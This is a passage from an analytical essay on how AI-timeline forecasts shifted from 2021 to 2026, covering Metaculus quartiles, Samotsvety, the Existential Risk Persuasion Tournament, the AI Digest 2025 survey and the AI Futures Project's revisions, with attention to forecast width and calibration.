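### Metaculus moved before ChatGPT

Metaculus users changed their forecasts at a different time. Their median date for "weakly general" AI climbed back to about 2047 in October 2021, then dropped steeply around April 2022. It stayed roughly level after that, and Alexander notes that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected it much. By the end of 2022, the medians on the platform's two main AGI questions were in the late 2020s or 2030s, depending on the question and the month.

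Most commenters on the platform attributed the drop to Google's language model PaLM, announced that April. PaLM resembled GPT-3 but used far more computing power, and its results suggested that models would keep improving with size as earlier research had predicted. A month later DeepMind described Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm.

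One user, Tenobrus, defended the revision: "Even though these results were predictable, they still remove uncertainty." This can be true, since a forecaster should become more certain when an expected trend continues. But the more confidently she expected the result, the less it should move her median. A drop of well over a decade suggests that users either had doubted the trend much more than this comment implies or were responding to something else.

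Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested one such cause. He had returned to the question in April and May after nearly two years away, and said he revised his forecast mostly because he tried to model the problem again. He thought splashy results often prompt people to reconsider arguments they could have considered earlier. If so, the timing of a revision is poor evidence of how surprising the result was.

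The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts answered between June and August 2022, just after both papers, and their median forecast for HLMI was still 2060. They made their large revision the following year. HLMI is a harder target than either Metaculus question, but that does not explain why Metaculus users revised their forecasts before ChatGPT and the researchers revised theirs after it. Metaculus users probably followed new papers more closely with timelines in mind, while many researchers reconsidered only when AI was being widely discussed.

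Published accounts of the Metaculus questions in 2022 and 2023 give medians without quartiles. The last full set before the drop is from February 2021, with a median of 2036 and quartiles of 2029 and 2059. A new median around 2030 would have been close to that lower quartile, so the revision was well within the uncertainty users had already expressed. It is unknown whether they became more certain afterwards.

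### Eight forecasts from Samotsvety

In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety published separate AGI forecasts from eight of its members. They defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for knowledge who can consult experts. In an adversarial test, the judges try hard to identify the machine.

| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Years from 10% to 90% |
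|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 | 50 |
| F4 | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 | 63 |
| F3 | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 | 93 |
| F8 | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 | 174 |
| F7 | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 | 224 |
| F9 | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 | 224 |
| F1 | 2028 | 2034 | None | – |
| F6 | 2025 | 2035 | None | – |

F1 and F6 gave no 90% date because they thought some other catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving.

Unlike the AI researchers, these forecasters mostly agreed with each other but were individually very uncertain. Six of their eight medians fell between 2034 and 2039, yet even the most confident forecaster's middle 80% spanned 50 years. Samotsvety's summary gives a "50% CI" of 2035 to 2047 for the average median date, which measures the spread of the eight medians but could be mistaken for the group's uncertainty. The group's average probabilities were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, which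 put the quartiles of the combined forecast at about 2029 and 2083, a range more than four times as wide as the "50% CI".

A few months earlier, nearly the same forecasters had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. The new forecast implies about a 50% chance by late 2042. Both forecasts imply about a 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 if it has not arrived by late 2042. The group had therefore raised its probability of early arrival without becoming more confident about what would happen if AGI did not arrive early.

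The earlier forecast gave only two probabilities, so any measure of its width is rough. A straight line from the present to the 32% point puts its lower quartile at about 2038, and its upper quartile was after 2100. By these estimates, the quartile range fell from more than 60 years to about 54, while the relative width rose from at least 5 to about 10. This is one of the clearer cases of a forecast becoming earlier and, in relative terms, wider.

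Surprise was only one of the causes. The group said it had used the latest AI systems and watched others build on them, but it also mentioned having had more time to think. Some members still gave weight to generic base rates, but the group as a whole now relied more on imagining AI progress year by year. Its track record came mostly from questions about geopolitics or technology that resolved within a year, so it provides little evidence about whether such wide intervals are right.

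### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over about four months in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions correlated with particular beliefs about long-term risks. The MATH and MMLU forecasts described earlier came from this tournament, which asked 172 questions.

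The superforecasters' median date for the first advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100, though only nine of them answered. The superforecasters' interval was wider in years (85 against 71), but the experts' was wider in relative terms because it began only seven years after they made their forecasts.

By 2025, 38 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given the four main AI outcomes, one of which concerned QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

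| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. A low probability on the outcome can come from a wrong median, a narrow spread or both, and these percentages don't show which. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the result is 80. She gave a 2.3% chance to a score at least that high. Either raising her median to 70 or doubling her standard deviation would have increased that to 16%, and doing both would have increased it to 31%.

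The direction of the misses suggests that low medians were at least part of the problem. If only the spread had been too narrow, some of the AI results should have been surprisingly low. The experts' advantage also seems to come mainly from their medians, since Steinhardt found in his 2023 comparison that they did better on MATH and MMLU because their medians were higher. However, the four results are not independent, because the same few language models drove progress on all of them.

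For a date forecast, it also matters whether the added uncertainty covers earlier or later dates. The superforecasters could have extended the late end of their Olympiad forecast by a century without making gold in 2025 any more likely. Most of the width in long-range AI forecasts is on the late side. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the forecast probability of HLMI took 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. Such a forecast leaves much more room for delays than for the early arrivals that have caused most of the recent surprises.

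Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. The median superforecaster expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but it removed only 0.01 million. Forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A general tendency to underestimate technology therefore can't explain the AI results.

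Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

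These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The result covers every topic in the tournament, so it does not prove that extending a trend would have beaten forecasters on AI. Assuming no change would have been a mistake on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose even faster than people expected.

Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so it doesn't help much in choosing between their long-range views. A more direct test comes in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will resolve a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute has since begun asking a new panel for quartiles as well as medians, as in *Experts and Superforecasters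 Update Their AI Timelines*, which makes later changes in the width of forecasts easier to follow.

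## Reasoning models and later dates, 2024 to 2025

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. No earlier model had scored more than 2%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had published FrontierMath less than two months earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed some of the problems, thought that solving them without a real expert would require something like a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and a lot of algebra software.

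There were reasons to discount the score a little. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark, had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions, and ran the test itself. In Epoch AI's own later tests, o3 scored at most about 18.7%, which was still nine times the old record. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* also urged caution. It suggested that OpenAI would have boasted about good results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, so its model probably did badly on them. The post added that OpenAI had given the model far more reasoning time than ordinary users get, and that the model often used this time to correct its own mistakes. AI models reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

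### A survey that o3 interrupted

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, was collecting forecasts when OpenAI announced o3. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took its survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The survey asked for forecasts of AI's best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, as well as AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology. The respondents were not typical of AI researchers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 had a combined median of 2047.

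According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the survey's leaderboard forecast before o3 and 275 after it. The earlier group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was roughly 10%, about 30 points below the final score of 40.7%. o3 therefore passed their forecast before 2025 began. The later group's median was roughly 50%, about 10 points above the final score.

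The median of all the forecasts, 40%, was very close to the actual result because it combined a group of forecasts that were much too low with a larger group that were somewhat too high.

The later group had good reason to raise its forecasts, but it seems to have expected the rapid gains to continue. The o3 announcement raised the record by 2.7 in log-odds, a scale that stretches scores near 0% and 100%. All of 2025 added only 0.8, or 1.1 measured from Epoch AI's own score for o3. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the results had made the same mistake, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%. Even 75% had seemed reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The researcher later blamed this partly on reacting too strongly to o3.

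The two groups answered the same question within weeks of each other, so o3 is the most likely reason for most of the gap. But the groups were made up of different people, so the comparison doesn't show anyone revising a forecast. Nor can we tell from the medians whether the later group was also less certain.

### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast. Epoch AI's results show how often those intervals contained the outcome:

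| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
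| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

RE-Bench has open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, on which a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the coverage figure for that question may be based on the lower score.

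The largest benchmark miss was 20 points, on Cybench. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. AI Digest also gave respondents an outdated record of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. If the median forecaster had expected the same gain in log-odds from 45%, the forecast would have been about 71%, so the outdated figure could explain nearly half the miss.

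The revenue forecast had a similar problem. Its $4.7 billion starting point was OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) from August 2024, and a better estimate for the end of the year was $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the better starting point, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. Most of the error therefore came from underestimating growth, even though the forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI.

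Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, but more than half of the forecasters' intervals contained it. Across all seven questions, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, and on the five benchmarks alone 81% did. In the study by Ben-David and colleagues, only 36% of company executives' intervals with the same stated probability contained the outcome.

But the 906 intervals in the survey were for only seven outcomes. If everyone had given the same interval on a question, either all of the intervals or none would have contained the outcome. A different year could therefore have produced a very different average coverage. Only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. The results are encouraging about this group, but they are weak evidence that AI forecasters in general had learned to give wide enough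 intervals.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made her forecasts a week before o3. She later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also forecast 2025 revenue of about $17 billion, and the outcome was 1.8 times that. For December 2026, her median revenue forecast was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. The 80th percentile was 2.7 times the median, so a proportionally equal miss would fall inside the new range.

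Shortly before the AI Digest survey opened, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave readers a longer test of the same skill in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). Half of the roughly 30 questions were yes-or-no, and the other half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how their forecasts were holding up.

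With about 15 ranges each, participants can check their own coverage instead of relying on a group average. A calibrated forecaster should miss one or two of the 15. If the questions were fully independent, which they aren't quite, a calibrated forecaster would miss five or more only about 1% of the time.

Carlini also argued for wide forecasts in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). Carlini would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if in five years they had become better and cheaper only in ordinary ways. The uncertainty is about which of two models of progress is right, so a few clear results could narrow it quickly.

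### The Metaculus quartiles for general AI

Metaculus users moved their forecasts for general AI earlier in the two months after o3, and then later again. Archived copies of the question's page record all three quartiles:

| Date of copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Quartile range | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 15.7 years | 7.1 |
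| 22 February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 11.5 years | 8.1 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 16.6 years | 6.6 |

The two measures of width moved in opposite directions both times the dates changed. When the dates moved earlier, the range shrank by four years but the relative width rose. When the dates moved later, the range grew by five years but the relative width fell.

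The passage of time explains part of the rise in relative width. If the Metaculus dates from December had not changed, relative width would still have reached 7.5 by late February because the lower quartile was getting closer. The rest came from the early part of the distribution. Between the two copies, the time left until the lower quartile fell by 37%, compared with 27% for the median and 28% for the upper quartile.

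In all three copies, the upper quartile was about 2.6 times as far away as the median, so users' uncertainty in the upper half of the distribution stayed the same relative to the median. In the lower half, the median was 2.7 times as far away as the lower quartile in December, 3.1 times in February and 2.6 times in October. Users gave more weight to a very early arrival in February, but no longer did by October.

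In October, after ten months of progress, the Metaculus community expected to wait slightly longer than it had in December. The quartiles of its December forecast were 2.6, 7.0 and 18.3 years away. In the October copy of the Metaculus page, they were 3.0, 7.6 and 19.6 years away.

o3 is an obvious candidate for the move in early 2025, but the record can't establish that it was the cause. The December copy dates from two days after the announcement, so it may already include some of the reaction. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January, which could also have shortened forecasts. The group of forecasters changed as well. By the rule described earlier, about 38 new or revised forecasts could substantially move a prediction made by 1,437 people. When Metaculus showed the February quartiles, the number of forecasters had risen by 62, so newcomers alone could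 have moved the median.

The stored dates of archived copies can also be wrong. One copy dated August 2025 links to a post published on 10 November 2026, so its Metaculus median of April 2030 dates from late 2026. The October 2025 copy's date is more reliable, because the page shows news from the day before. The December and February copies are at least in the right order, since the number of forecasters rises between them.

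Metaculus forecasts for "weakly general" AI moved much less after o3. On 21 December 2024 the lower quartile was September 2025, the median December 2026 and the upper quartile October 2029. Another copy of the forecast has a median only two months earlier. It includes 27 more forecasters, which suggests that it dates from early 2025. The median for general AI moved 21 months earlier at around the same time. If o3 caused that larger move, it mostly shortened the time users expected between weakly general and general AI.

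Forecasts for weakly general AI then moved later too. The Metaculus median was May 2027 by 18 July 2025 and October 2027 by the end of October 2025. The interquartile range grew only slightly, from 4.1 years in December 2024 to 4.4 years in the Metaculus copy from 31 August 2025. Relative width doubled over the same period, from 6.6 to 13.3, but it is not a useful measure here because the lower quartile was so close to the forecast date.

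### Mode, median and model in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superhuman AI within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among its authors. For both, 2027 was the mode, or most likely year, for AGI, though the title led many readers to think they expected it that year. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A forecast with a long right tail peaks before its median, so a forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI will probably arrive later.

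Newspapers later compared the 2027 mode with the authors' newer medians, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030 between April and November 2025, a shift of two years, while counting from the 2027 mode gives three. Some articles also attributed results from the group's forecasting model to Kokotajlo when they came from Lifland's settings. The model can also give two different central dates for one person, because running it once with every input at its median doesn't always give the same date as the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs.

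Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, kept these quantities apart. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. They used two models and then gave an overall forecast that allowed for whatever the models left out. All the intervals below are 80% intervals:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic |
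|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
| Time-horizon model, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | – |
| Overall forecast, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

The first model extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the AI model completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best AI model had a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He expected the horizon to double every 4.5 months.

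Much of that enormous range had little effect on the forecast. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant and a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. (The other 10% was for slowing growth.) With the first doubling fixed at 4.5 months and the model's smaller adjustments ignored, the time needed works out as follows:

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
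|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1,200 years | 8.7 years | 3.4 years |

Moving from one end of Lifland's interval to the other changes the arrival date by about five years if doublings take a constant time, but by only one year if they speed up. With that speedup, even an infinite horizon would take just 45 months, because 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45. So a forecaster can enter a very wide range for one input and still get a narrow forecast if another assumption makes that input almost irrelevant.

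The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench. It then adds the time to overcome obstacles that the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and unclear instructions. Its simulations treat the obstacles as correlated, so if one takes longer than expected, the others probably do too. This widens the range of the total, because delays on some obstacles are less likely to cancel out quick progress on others. Lifland also allowed about 5.5 months, with an interval from 1 to 30 months, for obstacles that nobody had thought of.

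In May 2025 Lifland revised both models in response to readers' feedback, and both sets of dates became later. The time-horizon model's 80% interval grew from 14 years to 26, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029. This is a clear case of widening, but it was prompted by criticism of the model rather than a new AI result. In December 2025 the authors disclosed a coding error in the benchmarks-and-gaps model that had exaggerated how much partly automated research would speed up progress, shifting the model's median by about nine months.

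A model's interval can't account for mistakes of that kind, which is a good reason to make the overall forecast wider. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a critique from the forecasting company FutureSearch, similarly argued that people who forecast within a model find it hard to consider every factor. Lifland and Jurkovic had both made some allowance for this. Jurkovic's overall interval reached 2040, seven years past the end of the time-horizon model's interval, and Lifland's overall median was two or three years later than his models' medians.

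### Why the authors moved their dates later

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both authors' medians for AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
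| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

Both moved later by more than the passage of time can explain. Between January and November, the time left until Kokotajlo's median rose from about two and a half years to more than four and a half. (In 2026 both authors moved their dates earlier again.)

Kokotajlo made his first revision in February 2025, just after Metaculus users had moved their forecasts in the opposite direction. He said his main reason was an early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, and that he probably found it convincing because of events such as the "pretraining slowdown", the smaller gains from training ever larger models. Careful forecasters could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the same news, depending on whether they gave more weight to o3 or to the slowdown.

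Surprise played a larger role in the summer. Lifland attributed his July revision partly to corrections to the model and partly to "downlift", METR's finding that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. Kokotajlo's explanation in August, quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), was "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general". In November, Lifland moved his date to 2035 after early results from a new model. As in 2020 and 2022, these forecasters changed their dates at least as much because of rebuilt models as because of surprise at AI progress.

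The AI Digest survey gave them little reason to move their dates in either direction. Kokotajlo came eighth among the 138 people who forecast before o3, though his RE-Bench forecast was too high. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, and chance could easily explain the small difference. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts does not settle when AGI will arrive.

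The history lists only medians, so it can't show whether either author's overall forecast became wider during 2025. Lifland's June forecast gives slightly more information. His median had moved later, to about 2032, but he still gave AGI a 15% to 20% chance of arriving by 2027, within two and a half years.

FutureSearch had expected superhuman coders much later than its co-authors, with a median of 2033 and an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. In October 2025 it took their revisions as "light" evidence that its own forecast had been closer to the truth. But their move towards its forecast didn't make that forecast more accurate, and all the median dates were still in the future. FutureSearch acknowledged that if the takeoff came in 2029 or 2032, its co-authors' forecasts would have been closer.

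## Timelines shorten again in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. They moved them earlier three times in 2026, in April, August and November. The AI Futures Project also published percentiles for some of these forecasts, so we can track their width as well as their medians for part of the year.

### From January to August

The first three rounds of 2026 forecasts concern the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for full automation of coding. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), dated 30 December, gives the January baseline, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April medians. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August percentiles, including Halstead's first forecast.

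| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, January | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Lifland, April | – | Mid-2030 | – |
| Lifland, August | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Kokotajlo, January | – | Late 2029 | – |
| Kokotajlo, April | – | Mid-2028 | – |
| Kokotajlo, August | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, August | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

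In January both forecasters gave wider distributions than their model's. Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar allowance in April 2025 and thought it had proved right. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but moved probability towards both ends. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

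Kokotajlo also wrote that he had some private information and expected his next revision to shorten his timelines somewhat. Under the martingale property, he should have revised immediately unless he also saw a small chance of a larger revision toward longer timelines. In April he moved his median about a year and a half earlier.

The April revisions were partly a response to surprise. AI Futures Project said AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. In January, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought the time horizon METR measures was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

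By August, Lifland's median was two and a half years earlier than in January and his 90th percentile about 14 years earlier, but his 10th percentile had hardly moved. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles shrank from about 57 years to 43. Relative to the time left, the later half of his forecast widened, with the 90th percentile going from 9 times as far away as the median to 13 times. The median stayed about 4 times as far away as the 10th percentile. That ratio would have risen to nearly 7 if he had left his dates alone, so his revisions made the earlier half narrower than it would otherwise have been.

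Kokotajlo's forecast narrowed much more. In August he gave only a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030. A lognormal curve fitted to his January median and his 6% chance of no AGI by 2050 would put the 90th percentile in the early 2040s. Comparing the two dates overstates the narrowing somewhat, because AGI is harder to achieve than the Automated Coder, but probably not by a decade.

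A change of definition may also have shortened the tails. From August, the authors forecast what would happen if AI progress went as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Their earlier materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, although some of the authors had in practice assumed there would be none. Removing the chance of a slowdown brings the late dates forward most, so part of Lifland's 14-year shift could come from this change. A forecast of the actual date would need to include that chance.

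### Whether agreement between methods justified more confidence

Lifland and colleagues said in August that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their evidence and modelling had improved. They had previously used only METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. They had since added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. All three methods gave similar dates.

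The uplift method is the simplest to check. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that

time left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. But present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, put it at 4 on average. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029.

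The agreement between the three methods did not test those inputs, because the same authors chose central values for all of them. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they could have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own inputs. The methods also shared most of the AI Futures Model. They estimated the computing power that an Automated Coder requires in different ways, but used the same projections of computing power, human labour and automation to estimate when a company would meet that requirement.

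Agreement between methods should narrow a forecast more when their errors are more independent. Averaging the estimates of three equally uncertain methods gives a standard deviation 42% smaller than that of any one method if their errors are independent, but only 7% smaller if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The project combined its methods in a weighted mixture, like a linear pool of forecasters, so the combined forecast is as wide as a typical single method's even when the methods agree.

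Kokotajlo went further and made his final forecast slightly more confident than the mixture. Halstead, by contrast, thought the model was too confident. With Halstead's inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%. Halstead's reasons included rough input data and unforeseen factors, which would affect all three methods at once. Because the methods had so much in common, Halstead's adjustment was easier to justify than Kokotajlo's.

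### Disagreement between the three forecasters

The three forecasters' August medians spanned only 26 months and their 10th percentiles only five months, but their 90th percentiles spanned four decades. They therefore mostly agreed about how soon the Automated Coder could arrive, but disagreed about how long it could take. Lifland's uncertainty was far larger than the gap between his median and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's 80% interval covered just over three years, which was similar in size to that gap.

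Lifland had traced the disagreement to its sources in April, in a reply to a reader published by the AI Futures Project. The model gave June 2028 with every input at Kokotajlo's median. Using Lifland's doubling time of 4.5 months moved the date to October 2028. Changing the required time horizon from Kokotajlo's 1 year to Lifland's 125 years moved it to December 2029, a month later than the date with all of Lifland's inputs. Most of the gap therefore came from the required time horizon, which no existing data can settle. A forecaster who learns that a well-informed colleague's estimate is 125 times as high has a reason to widen their own range.

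Some forecasters also changed their distributions after further thought. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter put the lower quartile for full automation of AI research at about mid-2028 and the median at early 2031. The commenter soon wrote that these figures did not accurately reflect their views, and that more careful thought had moved their estimates somewhat later. Another reader asked the project to plot how its whole distributions had changed over time, not only the medians.

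### METR's estimate and the November forecasts

In November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It used an Anthropic index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had been rising by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as the earlier rate of about 15. The 95% interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

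METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which they called "very unexpected". Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a speed-up of that size came about five months later.

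This differed from the model's prediction, but that does not necessarily mean the forecast failed, because the final forecasts included adjustments that the model did not. The 1.7 is also an estimate and could be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3. If 80% of it came from AI, the speed-up due to AI would be between about 1.2 and 2.6. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to 凤凰网, the published curve supports the 1.9, but there is much less public evidence for the 80% or the 1.7.

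The authors' timelines shortened considerably between August and November. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace all of a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. In November every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

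Measured in years, the centre of these forecasts almost certainly narrowed. Each author now put more than half the probability for the superhuman researcher into a single calendar year, whereas Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had previously spread the first half of his probability over the whole period to the end of 2028. These figures do not show how the tails changed, because a forecaster who puts 55% on 2027 could spread the other 45% over two years or over fifty.

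The surprise made Lifland less certain whether the white-collar milestone would arrive before 2028, even though it brought his central dates closer together. A straight line between his August percentiles gives about an 18% chance of an Automated Coder before 2028, and his chance for the harder white-collar milestone must have been lower. His uncertainty in August, measured as *π*(1 − *π*), was therefore at most about 0.15, whereas any probability from 35% to 65% gives at least 0.23.

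One of the project's November methods shows how a surprise can narrow a forecast too much. It kept only the existing simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. This follows Bayes' rule for a forecaster who is sure that the model is right and the measurement is exact. But the measurement was uncertain, and it had less than a 4% chance under the model. Filtering selects the least wrong versions of the model but cannot account for an error they all share.

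The authors used other methods too. Extrapolating the recent rate of progress in research judgement gave July or September 2027, extrapolating Anthropic's automation of its research gave late 2027, and extrapolating the productivity gains staff reported gave mid-2028. The central dates spanned more than a year. If agreement between methods was a reason for more confidence in August, this disagreement was a reason to lower it in November. The authors also looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions, which is another reason to keep the intervals wide.

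### Other reactions to METR's report

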